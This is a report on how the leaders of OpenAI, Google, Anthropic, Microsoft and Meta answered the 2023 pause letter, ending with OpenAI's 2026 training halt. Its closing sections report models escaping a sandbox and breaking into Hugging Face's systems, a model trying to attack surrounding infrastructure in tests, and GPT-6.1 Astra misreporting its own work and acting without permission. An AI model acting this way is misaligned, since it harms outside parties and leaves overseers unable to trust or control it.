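# How the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta answered the March 2023 AI pause letter

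## What the letter asked the labs to do

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the text with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. The institute names no AI company among its advisers. Other signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

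The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on Wednesday 29 March, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). It asked for a pause of at least six months. Counted from the letter's date, that six-month window would have run to 22 September 2023.

Counts of the letter's signatures vary by date and source. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March, and *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) reported more than 1,200 the next morning. On 31 March, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) claimed over 30,000, but the institute's PDF of the letter shows 27,565 on 5 May. The newsletter probably included names that the institute had not yet checked, since pranksters had added false ones in the first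 days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was briefly listed although he had not signed. The letter's web page has since shown an undated count of 31,810.

Five companies matter most for what followed. Sam Altman ran OpenAI. Satya Nadella ran Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and used its models in the Bing search engine. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers, and Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta, the owner of Facebook. Two people could speak for Google. Sundar Pichai was chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis led DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. In April 2023, about a month after the letter, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chief executive, the title Goudarzi (2023) gives him in May, and reported to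 Pichai.

None of these six signed. The only people from the five companies in the institute's sample of prominent signatories are three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Krakovna also co-founded the institute.

### Training, deployment and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. After the run, developers fine-tune the model, adjusting it with far less computation, and test it. Deployment means making the model available to users, in a chatbot or as a paid service that other software can call. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, usually counted in FLOP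 (floating-point operations), and is a rough measure of a model's scale.

Months can separate a model's training from its release. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by the summer of 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the company had waited six months after training before making it public. A halt in training during the window would therefore have had little visible effect on products until later, and a company could have launched a new model in the summer of 2023 without having trained anything since March. Whether a company launched a product is thus weak evidence of whether it had paused.

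### The request, clause by clause

The letter's central request was for labs to pause "immediately", which covered training runs already under way as well as planned ones. The institute wanted them to stop before negotiating terms or settling rules.

The phrase "at least 6 months" is less clear. A calendar pause lasts for a fixed time regardless of what people learn during it, while a conditional pause begins when a stated danger sign appears and ends when the developer passes a stated safety test. The letter's request has the form of a calendar pause with a minimum length and no maximum, but it also says that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The letter gives no test for this condition and names nobody to judge whether a lab has met it.

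Readers immediately questioned the request for a pause of "at least" six months. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI to work on safety, asked in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* why the drafters had chosen six months and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. He wanted a more coherent reason before supporting a halt. In the LessWrong discussion under *FLI open letter*, one critic declined to sign, arguing that no protocol could prove a future system safe within six months and that signing would imply otherwise. Another participant replied that "at least" made the request compatible with an indefinite pause. The wording therefore allowed people who wanted a short break to organise and people who wanted scaling to stop for good to sign the same letter, and a company that opposed a permanent stop had grounds to suspect that the request for a short one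 was meant to lead to it.

The letter set the ceiling at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not define "powerful." Kahn pointed this out on the day of publication, adding that capability had tended to rise with a model's size and the number of chips needed to train it. Two days later the institute wrote in its FAQs that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This measure is practical because a lab can count the operations in a run before it starts, whereas it learns what a model can do only by training and testing it.

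But the institute proposed no number. The obvious limit was the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Outside estimates later put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, but at the time a rival that wanted to stay below GPT-4 could only guess. A compute limit would also leave labs other ways to make their systems more capable. One LessWrong commenter expected labs under such a limit to put more effort into getting more capability from the same amount of compute, and thought this kind of research was more dangerous.

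The letter asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable". A company could announce a pause in a statement, but the letter described no inspection or reporting scheme to verify it. Outsiders in 2023 had no dependable way to see what a company was running in its data centres, so the public would have had to take its word. The letter does mention "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, but it lists them among the measures that governments still had to create and that the pause was meant to allow time for.

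The pause was also to include "all key actors", so the letter was asking for a coordinated pause, in which the main developers stop together by agreement or by law, rather than a pause by one company while its rivals carry on. The institute reasoned that the labs would like to stop but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public promise by all of them would remove the pressure. It offered no evidence about what the executives privately wanted. The letter did not name the key actors, and the FAQs described them only as "a very small pool". A chief executive could therefore agree that a joint halt would be good, observe that none was on offer, and keep training without contradicting the letter's logic.

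If the labs could not arrange a pause "quickly", governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter set no deadline and named no government or existing law. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who leads the start-up Landing AI, wrote on Twitter that only governments could realistically enforce a pause and that they should not, because it would be anti-competitive and set a bad precedent for innovation policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, granted that lasting government enforcement would have serious downsides but argued that the objection did not apply to the initial six months, which companies were to undertake voluntarily. His reply holds only if the companies volunteer, because the letter's fallback is the government moratorium that Ng opposed.

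### What could continue, and what the time was for

The letter asked for less than much of the debate about it implied. It states that the pause would not apply to AI development in general, and the FAQs add that companies could go on selling systems already on the market. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI and Google could still gather training data, collect user data, experiment with fine-tuning and build plug-ins that connect a model to other software. A lab could also have redirected its chips to further work on GPT-4 and then trained a better successor six months later. The pause would have covered only training, so a company could still have released a stronger model that it had already finished.

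The letter asked the labs to use the pause mainly to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, under the scrutiny of outside auditors. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter cited the OECD's AI principles as precedent, but the passage it quoted requires only that AI systems work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker requirement, because engineers routinely accept some risk as reasonable, whereas the letter's criminal-court standard would require a developer to rule out any serious doubt. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter overall, said this burden of proof was his biggest worry and thought it came close to a de facto ban.

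The institute also wanted research to focus on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. It called on governments to establish AI regulators, a system of audits and certification, rules on liability for harm, watermarking to distinguish synthetic from real content, and public funding for safety research. Governments were also to prepare institutions for the economic and political disruption that AI would bring. The institute acknowledged in its FAQs that all this could not be done by September, but it hoped competing companies would start to coordinate within six months. It pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison supports the idea that scientists can pause and resume work, but the Asilomar rules covered particular kinds of experiment, and the letter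 had not yet defined the kind of training run it meant.

Mowshowitz thought the pause was valuable almost entirely for this groundwork, and expected it to have very little direct effect on the pace of progress. If a six-month pause would barely slow a leading lab, its executives had a weak excuse for refusing, but they could also argue that the halt itself would do little for safety.

### Why OpenAI stood at the centre

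The letter is addressed to all AI labs, but OpenAI is the only company it quotes in its main text. The quotation comes from "Planning for AGI and beyond", a February 2023 statement of how OpenAI meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any task. OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might become important for outsiders to review future systems before training began, and for the leading developers to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. The letter responds, "We agree. That point is now."

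Quoting OpenAI's own post was effective because it turned an outside demand into a question of timing that OpenAI had itself raised. But the letter also stretched what the company had written. A limit on the growth of compute still allows each model to be larger than the last, only by a smaller step, whereas the letter asked for no larger models at all. OpenAI had said that such a limit "may" be important, at a time it did not specify and as part of an agreement with others. This was a statement of plans, which a company can revise without breaking its word, rather than a commitment against which anyone could judge its later conduct. The same post did favour public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, which is the idea of a conditional pause, but it set no such standard.

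To support its claim that top labs acknowledged profound risks, the letter also cited in its notes an ABC News interview in which Altman said he was a little scared of the technology, and a *Time* article in which Hassabis urged caution.

The use of GPT-4 as the threshold drew even more attention to OpenAI than the quotation did. Digital Trends' *Tech leaders call for pause of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 development* replaced the general phrase with the names of future OpenAI products. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, objected on 30 March that the threshold was just above OpenAI's best model and so gave everyone else time to catch up. A LessWrong commenter also argued that only OpenAI would really have to halt, and that losing its lead might leave several companies level with one another. Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters, "This is not about one company," and said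 that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, according to *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The pause would have stopped any lab about to start a larger training run than GPT-4's, whether it was OpenAI or Google, but a lab still working up to GPT-4's level could have trained as before. Outsiders in March 2023 did not know which labs were about to start such a run.

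According to Gizmodo, Altman said at the MIT event in April that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5 "right now". The claim that such a version existed rests on his account. The published letter does not mention GPT-5, and its wording is the same in the copy that Mowshowitz reproduced soon after publication, the PDF of 5 May and the institute's web page. The institute says that the letter reached social media before its planned release, but it does not mention any change to the text in its explanation.

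## What OpenAI's leaders said in public and under oath

Altman was right that an earlier version of the letter named GPT-5. Wired's report of 29 March 2023, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quotes a request to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". Wired later noted below the article that an earlier draft of the letter had contained an error and that it had updated the story to reflect the final version. The rumour that GPT-5 was in training predated the letter. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), the bank Morgan Stanley had claimed this in a February analysis based on Nvidia's chip sales.

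Much of what OpenAI's leaders said about the letter over the next ten weeks denied that clause. The published letter asked more broadly for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4. A company can truthfully deny that it is training GPT-5 without saying whether it would agree to such a halt.

### The first replies, March and April 2023

The earliest reply, in the same Wired article, came from OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong. She said that the company was not currently training GPT-5 and that, after training GPT-4, it had spent more than six months on the model's safety and alignment (making it behave as people intend). Wired reported no answer from Wong on whether OpenAI would join a pause.

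Altman spoke next, on 13 April, by video link to an event at MIT, where the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman asked him about the letter. On GPT-5, Altman said, "We are not and won't for some time," and Gizmodo reported that he called the letter "sort of silly" for having claimed otherwise. He agreed that developers should move with caution and that "the safety bar has got to increase" as systems become more capable, but he did not think the letter was the best way to bring this about. He also complained that it lacked technical detail and did not address the safety problems of products that OpenAI was building on GPT-4.

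In late April Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who led OpenAI's research, product and safety teams, gave the Associated Press an interview, reprinted in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*. She said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, and was the first of the company's leaders to give a specific period for that denial. She called some of the risks in the letter "completely valid" and said that governments should regulate these systems. But she said that signing a letter was not an effective way to build safety mechanisms or coordinate the companies, and pointed instead to OpenAI's work with other developers on basic safety standards for deployment.

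Murati also objected that the letter contained claims about OpenAI's work on GPT-4 and GPT-5 that were "just plain untrue". Her objection about GPT-5 was out of date, because the published text had made no claim about GPT-5 for almost four weeks. Altman had been more careful at MIT, where he attributed the error to an earlier version of the letter.

Wong, Altman and Murati all cited the roughly six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 before releasing it. The testing is evidence of care in deployment, but it has little bearing on the letter's request, because GPT-4 was already trained when the testing began and testing it did not prevent OpenAI from training other models.

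### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

The most precise statement came at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The committee published the official record as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, swore in Altman and two other witnesses: Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal placed in the record a Future of Life Institute memorandum dated the day before the hearing.

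Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised the pause late in the session. He listed harms from AI, including lost jobs, invasion of privacy and damage to elections, and described the letter as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders for a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development". He asked the witnesses whether those leaders were right and whether they joined them.

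Marcus, the only witness who had signed the letter, answered before Altman and corrected the description of it. He said that about 27,000 people had signed, and that they had asked only for a halt to systems like GPT-5 while supporting more research on trustworthy AI. But he declined to defend the letter's central request. When Hawley asked whether he backed a moratorium on anything beyond GPT-4, Marcus replied that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on deployment until developers could make a good case that a product was safe. He worried most about systems that reach something like 100 million people without outside review, and he said of the next training run, "I don't know that we need to pause that particular project".

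Hawley then asked Altman whether he would pause further development for six months or longer. Altman began by saying that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to deploy it. He said the company was "not currently training what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months.

He also said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He thought the important things were audits, red teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He was not sure what everyone would do after a six-month pause: "Do we pause for another six?" OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for releasing GPT-4, which he thought was a better direction than "a calendar-clock pause". He expected that OpenAI would at times find something it did not understand and really would need to pause, "but we don't see that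 yet".

Hawley asked Altman whether his last words meant that he was comfortable with existing AI. Altman said he had meant something narrower. He said OpenAI saw risky behaviour in deployed systems and sometimes had to withdraw features or add limits, but it had seen no reason to refrain from training a new model, nothing so worrying that the company might "create something dangerous even in that process, let alone the deployment". He added, "But that may happen."

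Montgomery said that companies should use the time to prioritise ethics and responsible technology rather than stop development. Hawley asked whether a pause would help people write safety protocols. She doubted that a pause was practical, and Hawley turned to whether people harmed by AI should be able to sue.

Altman never answered yes or no, but in substance he declined. He rejected the form of the pause and saw no reason to hold back from training a new model, though he also said OpenAI had no current intention of doing what most people thought the letter was about.

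### What the wordings cover

Altman spoke about GPT-5 again in early June at an Economic Times event in India. He said there was a lot of work to do before GPT-5 and that OpenAI was "nowhere close to it". The Decoder reported that the company was looking at new ideas it thought GPT-5 would need but was not yet ready to start concrete work. It also reported that Altman mentioned safety audits but gave no timetable.

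| Date in 2023 | Speaker and setting | On the present | On the future | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Wong, to Wired | Not currently training GPT-5 | Nothing | Not at all |
| 13 April | Altman, at MIT | "We are not" | "Won't for some time" | No end date |
| Late April | Murati, to the Associated Press | Not training GPT-5 | No plans in the next six months | Late October |
| 16 May | Altman, to the Senate, under oath | Not currently training "what will be GPT-5" | No plans in the next six months | 16 November |
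| Early June | Altman, in India | Not ready to begin | "Nowhere close" | No end date |

Altman's sworn statement covered a period that ended 55 days after the six-month window closed on 22 September. It did not cover the first 55 days of the window, from 22 March to the hearing, because Altman testified only about what OpenAI was doing that day and what it planned. The evidence for those weeks is the three earlier denials, all unsworn and in the present tense. If all the statements were true and the plans held, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during the window.

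That is a good deal less than a pause, for two reasons.

Every denial concerns GPT-5, but the letter covered any system more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI decides which model it calls GPT-5, so it could train a system stronger than GPT-4 under another name and each denial would still be true. SiliconANGLE noted in April that Altman had not said OpenAI was pausing its other neural networks, and Gizmodo, following The Verge, made the related point that the company could improve GPT-4 without giving it a new number. The phrase "what will be GPT-5" is slightly broader, since it covers a training run whose product OpenAI had not yet named, but it does not cover a model that OpenAI never intended to call GPT-5.

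None of these statements was a commitment. Those with a deadline only reported plans, and "We don't have plans" described OpenAI's intentions on the day of speaking. OpenAI could have adopted a plan on 17 May and begun a run in July, and Altman's testimony of 16 May would still have been true when he gave it. "Won't for some time" came closest to a promise, but it had no deadline.

The statements also concern training, a late step in making a model. A company can truthfully say that it is not training the new model while it collects data, tests ideas on small models and orders chips. Altman's June remarks about ideas OpenAI was examining for GPT-5 describe roughly that stage.

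If OpenAI's plans were as Altman and Murati described them, a promise to pause would have changed them very little. The company could have announced that it would train nothing above GPT-4's level until 22 September, and challenged its rivals to do the same, without giving up a GPT-5 run. But it would have lost the freedom to change its mind and to train other large models. Altman gave a different reason for refusing, that a fixed-length pause was the wrong tool, and both reasons may have played a part.

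### What the oath adds

The official record notes only that the witnesses took an oath. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) includes Blumenthal's wording, that the testimony would be "the truth, the whole truth, nothing but the truth". Under US federal law, a sworn witness who wilfully makes a material statement they do not believe commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. This penalty did not apply to Altman's remarks at MIT or in India.

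The oath gives most weight to the simplest part of Altman's answer, about whether OpenAI was training GPT-5 on 16 May. He would have known, as would many employees, so a false answer would have been a serious risk for a small gain. The oath also gives some weight to his claim about plans, although a plan is harder to prove than a training run. A prosecutor would have to show that a plan existed that day and that Altman knew it was a plan rather than an ambition or an option.

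The oath adds no weight to Altman's opinions about the letter, and it did not bind OpenAI to anything after the hearing. An oath also does not oblige a witness to fill gaps left by the questioner. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and that the remedy is for the questioner to press further. Hawley did not ask whether OpenAI was training any other system more powerful than GPT-4, which was the question the letter had raised. Checking whether Altman's denial was accurate requires evidence from outside the hearing.

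### Altman's objections to the letter

At MIT, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The criticism is fair but incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's FAQs had suggested training compute as a measure two weeks before he spoke, and only OpenAI could supply the figure for GPT-4. OpenAI had withheld that figure, along with the model's size and hardware, from its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and safety. Gizmodo quoted the report in its coverage of the MIT event.

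Altman's testimony narrowed the difference further. Senator Jon Ossoff asked him how a law should define the systems it regulates. Altman said the easiest way would be a compute threshold, which regulators would have to move as algorithms improved. He said he would prefer capability thresholds, and gave as examples a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. The compute threshold is close to the institute's answer. The capability thresholds are more detailed than anything in the letter, though harder to apply before a training run.

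He identified a real limit of the request when he complained that the letter "totally left out" the safety problems of work built on GPT-4. In late March OpenAI had announced plugins, which let GPT-4 fetch outside information, run the code it writes and take actions for a user. A halt to new training would not have affected any of this. Marcus made much the same point to the Senate a month later. He testified that plugins had quickly led other developers to build Auto-GPT, a program with direct internet access and more power to act by itself, and that the security consequences were hard to predict.

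If products built on GPT-4 were the more pressing danger, that was a reason to restrict them as well as, or instead of, the next training run. Marcus accordingly concluded that companies should hold back deployment until they can show it is safe. Altman did not offer to halt plugins, although OpenAI was the company releasing these products. The letter asked for research to improve existing systems but proposed no limit on how companies used them.

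The institute had tried to meet the objection that nobody knew what would follow the six months. The letter proposed using the time to develop shared safety protocols, checked by outside experts, and new government institutions. On 12 April 2023, the day before Altman spoke at MIT, the institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a paper of recommendations for governments. It proposed that they require outside audits and certification, control access to large amounts of computing power, set up national AI agencies, and make developers liable for harm their systems cause. The remaining proposals were to prevent leaks of models, fund more safety research, and set standards for identifying AI-generated content.

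The institute therefore had an agenda for the six months, and Altman agreed with a good part of it. In his opening statement to the Senate he suggested that the government might license and test powerful models, covering their development as well as their release. When Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it a great analogy. But the institute had not set a rule for what would happen when the six months ended. None of its seven proposals is a test that a laboratory could pass to resume training, and most need legislation, which was unlikely to be in force by September. An engineer at a large technology company who had signed the letter told Wired that he doubted six months would be enough. Altman's question about pausing "for another six" was a good one, and the institute's only answer was that the letter had called for a pause of "at least" six months.

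### A date or a danger sign

Altman was arguing for a conditional pause instead of a calendar pause. A conditional pause holds up development only when there is some evidence of danger. It also has a natural end, whereas a calendar pause ends on a set date whether or not anything has become safer.

The argument for a fixed date is that a conditional pause works only if someone lists the danger signs beforehand, someone looks for them, and whoever decides that one has appeared is willing to stop. In May 2023 OpenAI had published no such list. Altman offered "something that we don't understand" as the trigger, but Marcus had told the same senators that even the makers of current systems did not entirely understand how they worked. Taken literally, Altman's condition had already been met. He presumably meant something alarming and new, but that left OpenAI to judge when it had appeared.

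Altman's call for standards that a model must pass "before training" also poses a difficulty, because an untrained model cannot pass or fail anything. The idea works if the standards apply to something that exists beforehand, such as the previous model's test results, the laboratory's security, or the planned amount of compute. Altman did not say which he meant, and the GPT-4 standards he proposed to build on concerned deployment.

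The two sides agreed on more than their language suggests, since both wanted audits and safety standards and accepted that governments should have a role. They disagreed about whether training should continue while people worked out the rules. The institute thought developers would not write good standards in the middle of a race, so a halt had to come first. Altman thought OpenAI could write them as it went, because nothing it had yet seen in training was dangerous. Readers who trust the laboratories to recognise a danger in time, and to stop when they do, will find his position reasonable. Those who doubt either will want a halt that does not depend on the laboratories' judgement, such as one set by date, because anyone can tell when a date has arrived.

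### The pause Altman predicted

Altman's prediction that OpenAI would one day need to pause came true in the summer of 2026. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI separately announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

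OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that training had stopped too. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

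The episode fits Altman's 2023 description quite well. OpenAI became worried about what a model might do during development, before any release, and stopped some training until it had improved its safeguards. Altman drew the connection himself, writing on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued, also on X, that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety bars rather than delaying for a fixed period. Altman had taken the same position before the Senate.

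The two-week halt also shows a weakness of conditional pauses, because a laboratory can stop at a danger sign only if it has thought to look for it. The halt followed an accident in which OpenAI's models had already broken into someone else's systems, so the danger sign was itself a harm. Until then OpenAI had monitored the training runs it judged riskiest, but not every run that used tools. It built a test based on the incident only afterwards. In that test its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in products, tried to break into surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

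OpenAI also had not specified in advance the conditions for restarting. It defined the new security requirements in the weeks after the incident, while parts of its work were paused. That is closer to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal to stop first and then write the rules, but OpenAI alone wrote the requirements and decided that it had met them. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and rigour of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

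The halt was also much smaller than the one the letter had requested. It involved one company, lasted two weeks for most of the affected runs and somewhat longer for the largest, and let smaller-scale training continue. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Still, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that the halt could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted that by September Altman had joined Amodei and other industry leaders in calling for slower development.

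In a better-known decision, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. For the Wall Street Journal, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

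OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after training it and finding the faults in testing. It had tested GPT-4 in much the same way for six months before releasing it. Zeff reported that the company would turn to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Such a decision would have satisfied Marcus, who wanted companies to withhold products until they could show them to be safe, but not the pause letter, which was about whether to train the next model at all.

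## What the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta said in interviews

OpenAI's leaders discussed the pause letter several times in the spring of 2023. The leaders of the other four companies said much less about it, and at first almost nothing. Fortune (2023) noted on 29 March that neither Microsoft nor Google had commented, and a day later Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, still found little response from the companies at the centre of the dispute. Most of what the four companies' leaders eventually said came in interviews that also covered other subjects, such as new products.

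To answer the letter directly, a leader would have to say whether their company would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and why. In many of the quotations that circulated at the time, the leaders said only that AI is risky or that governments should regulate it. Those quotations don't show what they thought of the letter, since a person can believe AI is dangerous and still think a six-month pause would be useless.

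### Google: Pichai

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who host the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, asked Pichai what he thought of the letter and of slowing the development of big models for six months. The episode came out on 31 March 2023, two days after the letter became public. Pichai said it was important to hear such concerns, and recalled a conversation with Musk eight years earlier, when Musk was already deeply worried about AI safety. He said he might not agree with every detail of the letter, but its spirit was "worth being out there".

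That answer did not address the six-month pause, so Roose asked whether Google would do it. Pichai replied that it was not clear to him how anyone would do that. Roose suggested emailing his engineers to tell them to take a six-month break. Pichai asked what that would mean if others were not doing the same, and Roose called it a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody wants to hold back alone. Pichai said he saw no effective way to pause "without getting governments involved". He added that the idea needed a lot more thought, according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023).

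Pichai's reason was that he thought the labs could not arrange a pause by themselves. He did not say that a pause would be bad if everyone took part, and he did not dispute the letter's account of the dangers. The letter called for a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause, but the hosts did not ask Pichai whether he wanted one. He did say that AI was "too important an area not to regulate", and too important not to regulate well, but he did not endorse a moratorium or say what Google would do if a government proposed one.

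No government was about to intervene. Meyer reported that on 29 March Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, told an Axios conference that people were talking about pulling the plug but that it was not clear there was "a single plug". A company that would pause only with governments involved could therefore expect to keep training for some time.

Pichai also praised the Asilomar conference, the precedent the institute had cited, as an example of experts working out voluntary frameworks. The example does not fit his main point well, because the biologists paused their experiments without waiting for a law. But they did not face Google's commercial pressures, so it does not show that a company could have paused alone.

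The hosts then asked Pichai about the more distant danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and how likely it was. He spoke about risk in general, saying that there was a spectrum of possibilities and that this was within it, but he gave no number. He said progress might hit a wall "two iterations down", though he did not expect it to, and that systems might also advance a great deal in two years. He compared AI with climate change because both affect everyone, saying "you can't unilaterally get safety in AI." This made him optimistic, since he thought a common danger would eventually create a shared will to deal with it.

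Pichai would not commit Google to a pause and cited other developers as the obstacle. He did not say whether he would have accepted a pause that covered those developers, or whether Google was training, or preparing to train, any model above the letter's limit.

### Google: Hassabis

Demis Hassabis spoke often about AI risk in 2023, but most of the remarks the press reported that year were not about the letter. At a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 May, he said that "very capable, very general systems" would probably arrive within a few years, according to Fortune (2023). That forecast could be a reason either to pause or to hurry.

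Hassabis was more cautious in Toronto on 24 October, a month after the proposed six-month pause would have ended. Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023) is a summary of his talk by the event's co-host. He said that AI was too important for the Silicon Valley habit of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them afterwards. He called the hype "a little bit out of control" and said that the way companies were advancing the frontier seemed more like the wild west than a considered effort. He also called for an international oversight body modelled on the UN's climate panel. He did not call for a pause in these remarks, though they are compatible with one.

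The same summary wrongly states that Hassabis co-signed the March letter. The error probably comes from confusing the letter with a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which he signed at the end of May. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) listed him among the leading figures who had "sat out" the earlier letter, and noted that the new statement dropped the contentious idea of a pause.

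Hassabis's own explanation for not signing came out three years later, in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. "I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help," Hassabis told Mallaby. He said that only the people who signed would have stopped, whereas a useful pause would need the whole world, including China. He also asked who would have monitored it.

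Both objections identify real gaps in the proposal, but they are as much reasons to improve it as to reject it. A laboratory head who wanted a monitored pause could have said so in March 2023 and asked rivals to help design the monitoring. The point about China was already common. Meyer quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who doubted that Chinese or Russian developers would stop even if the American companies somehow did.

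Hassabis also argued that a pause could have made things worse. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium on training during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a programming prodigy in a parent's garage might own a computer as powerful as a data centre. He said that there are only a few leading developers today and they all know each other, but that after such a moratorium safety would depend on "random actors". Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for computing power that builds up during a halt and that developers can use all at once when it ends.

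This argument is much weaker for a six-month pause than for a ten-year one. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years but only about 19% in six months, which is not enough to put a data centre in someone's garage. The letter called for a pause of at least six months and set no upper limit, so Hassabis could fairly worry about how long it would last. But the danger he described to Mallaby comes from a very long halt.

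His observation that there are only a few leading developers also supports the case for a joint pause. A small group of people who know one another could agree to one about as easily as any group could. If the group is likely to grow, as he expected, the early years are the best time to try.

Mallaby thinks Hassabis had a point and that a pause by itself would not have achieved much. He finds indirect support in Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also declined to sign. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down frontier development, by force if necessary. Both he and Hassabis thought six months would do little, but Yudkowsky believed the letter should have asked for far more, so his refusal is not evidence that laboratories should have carried on.

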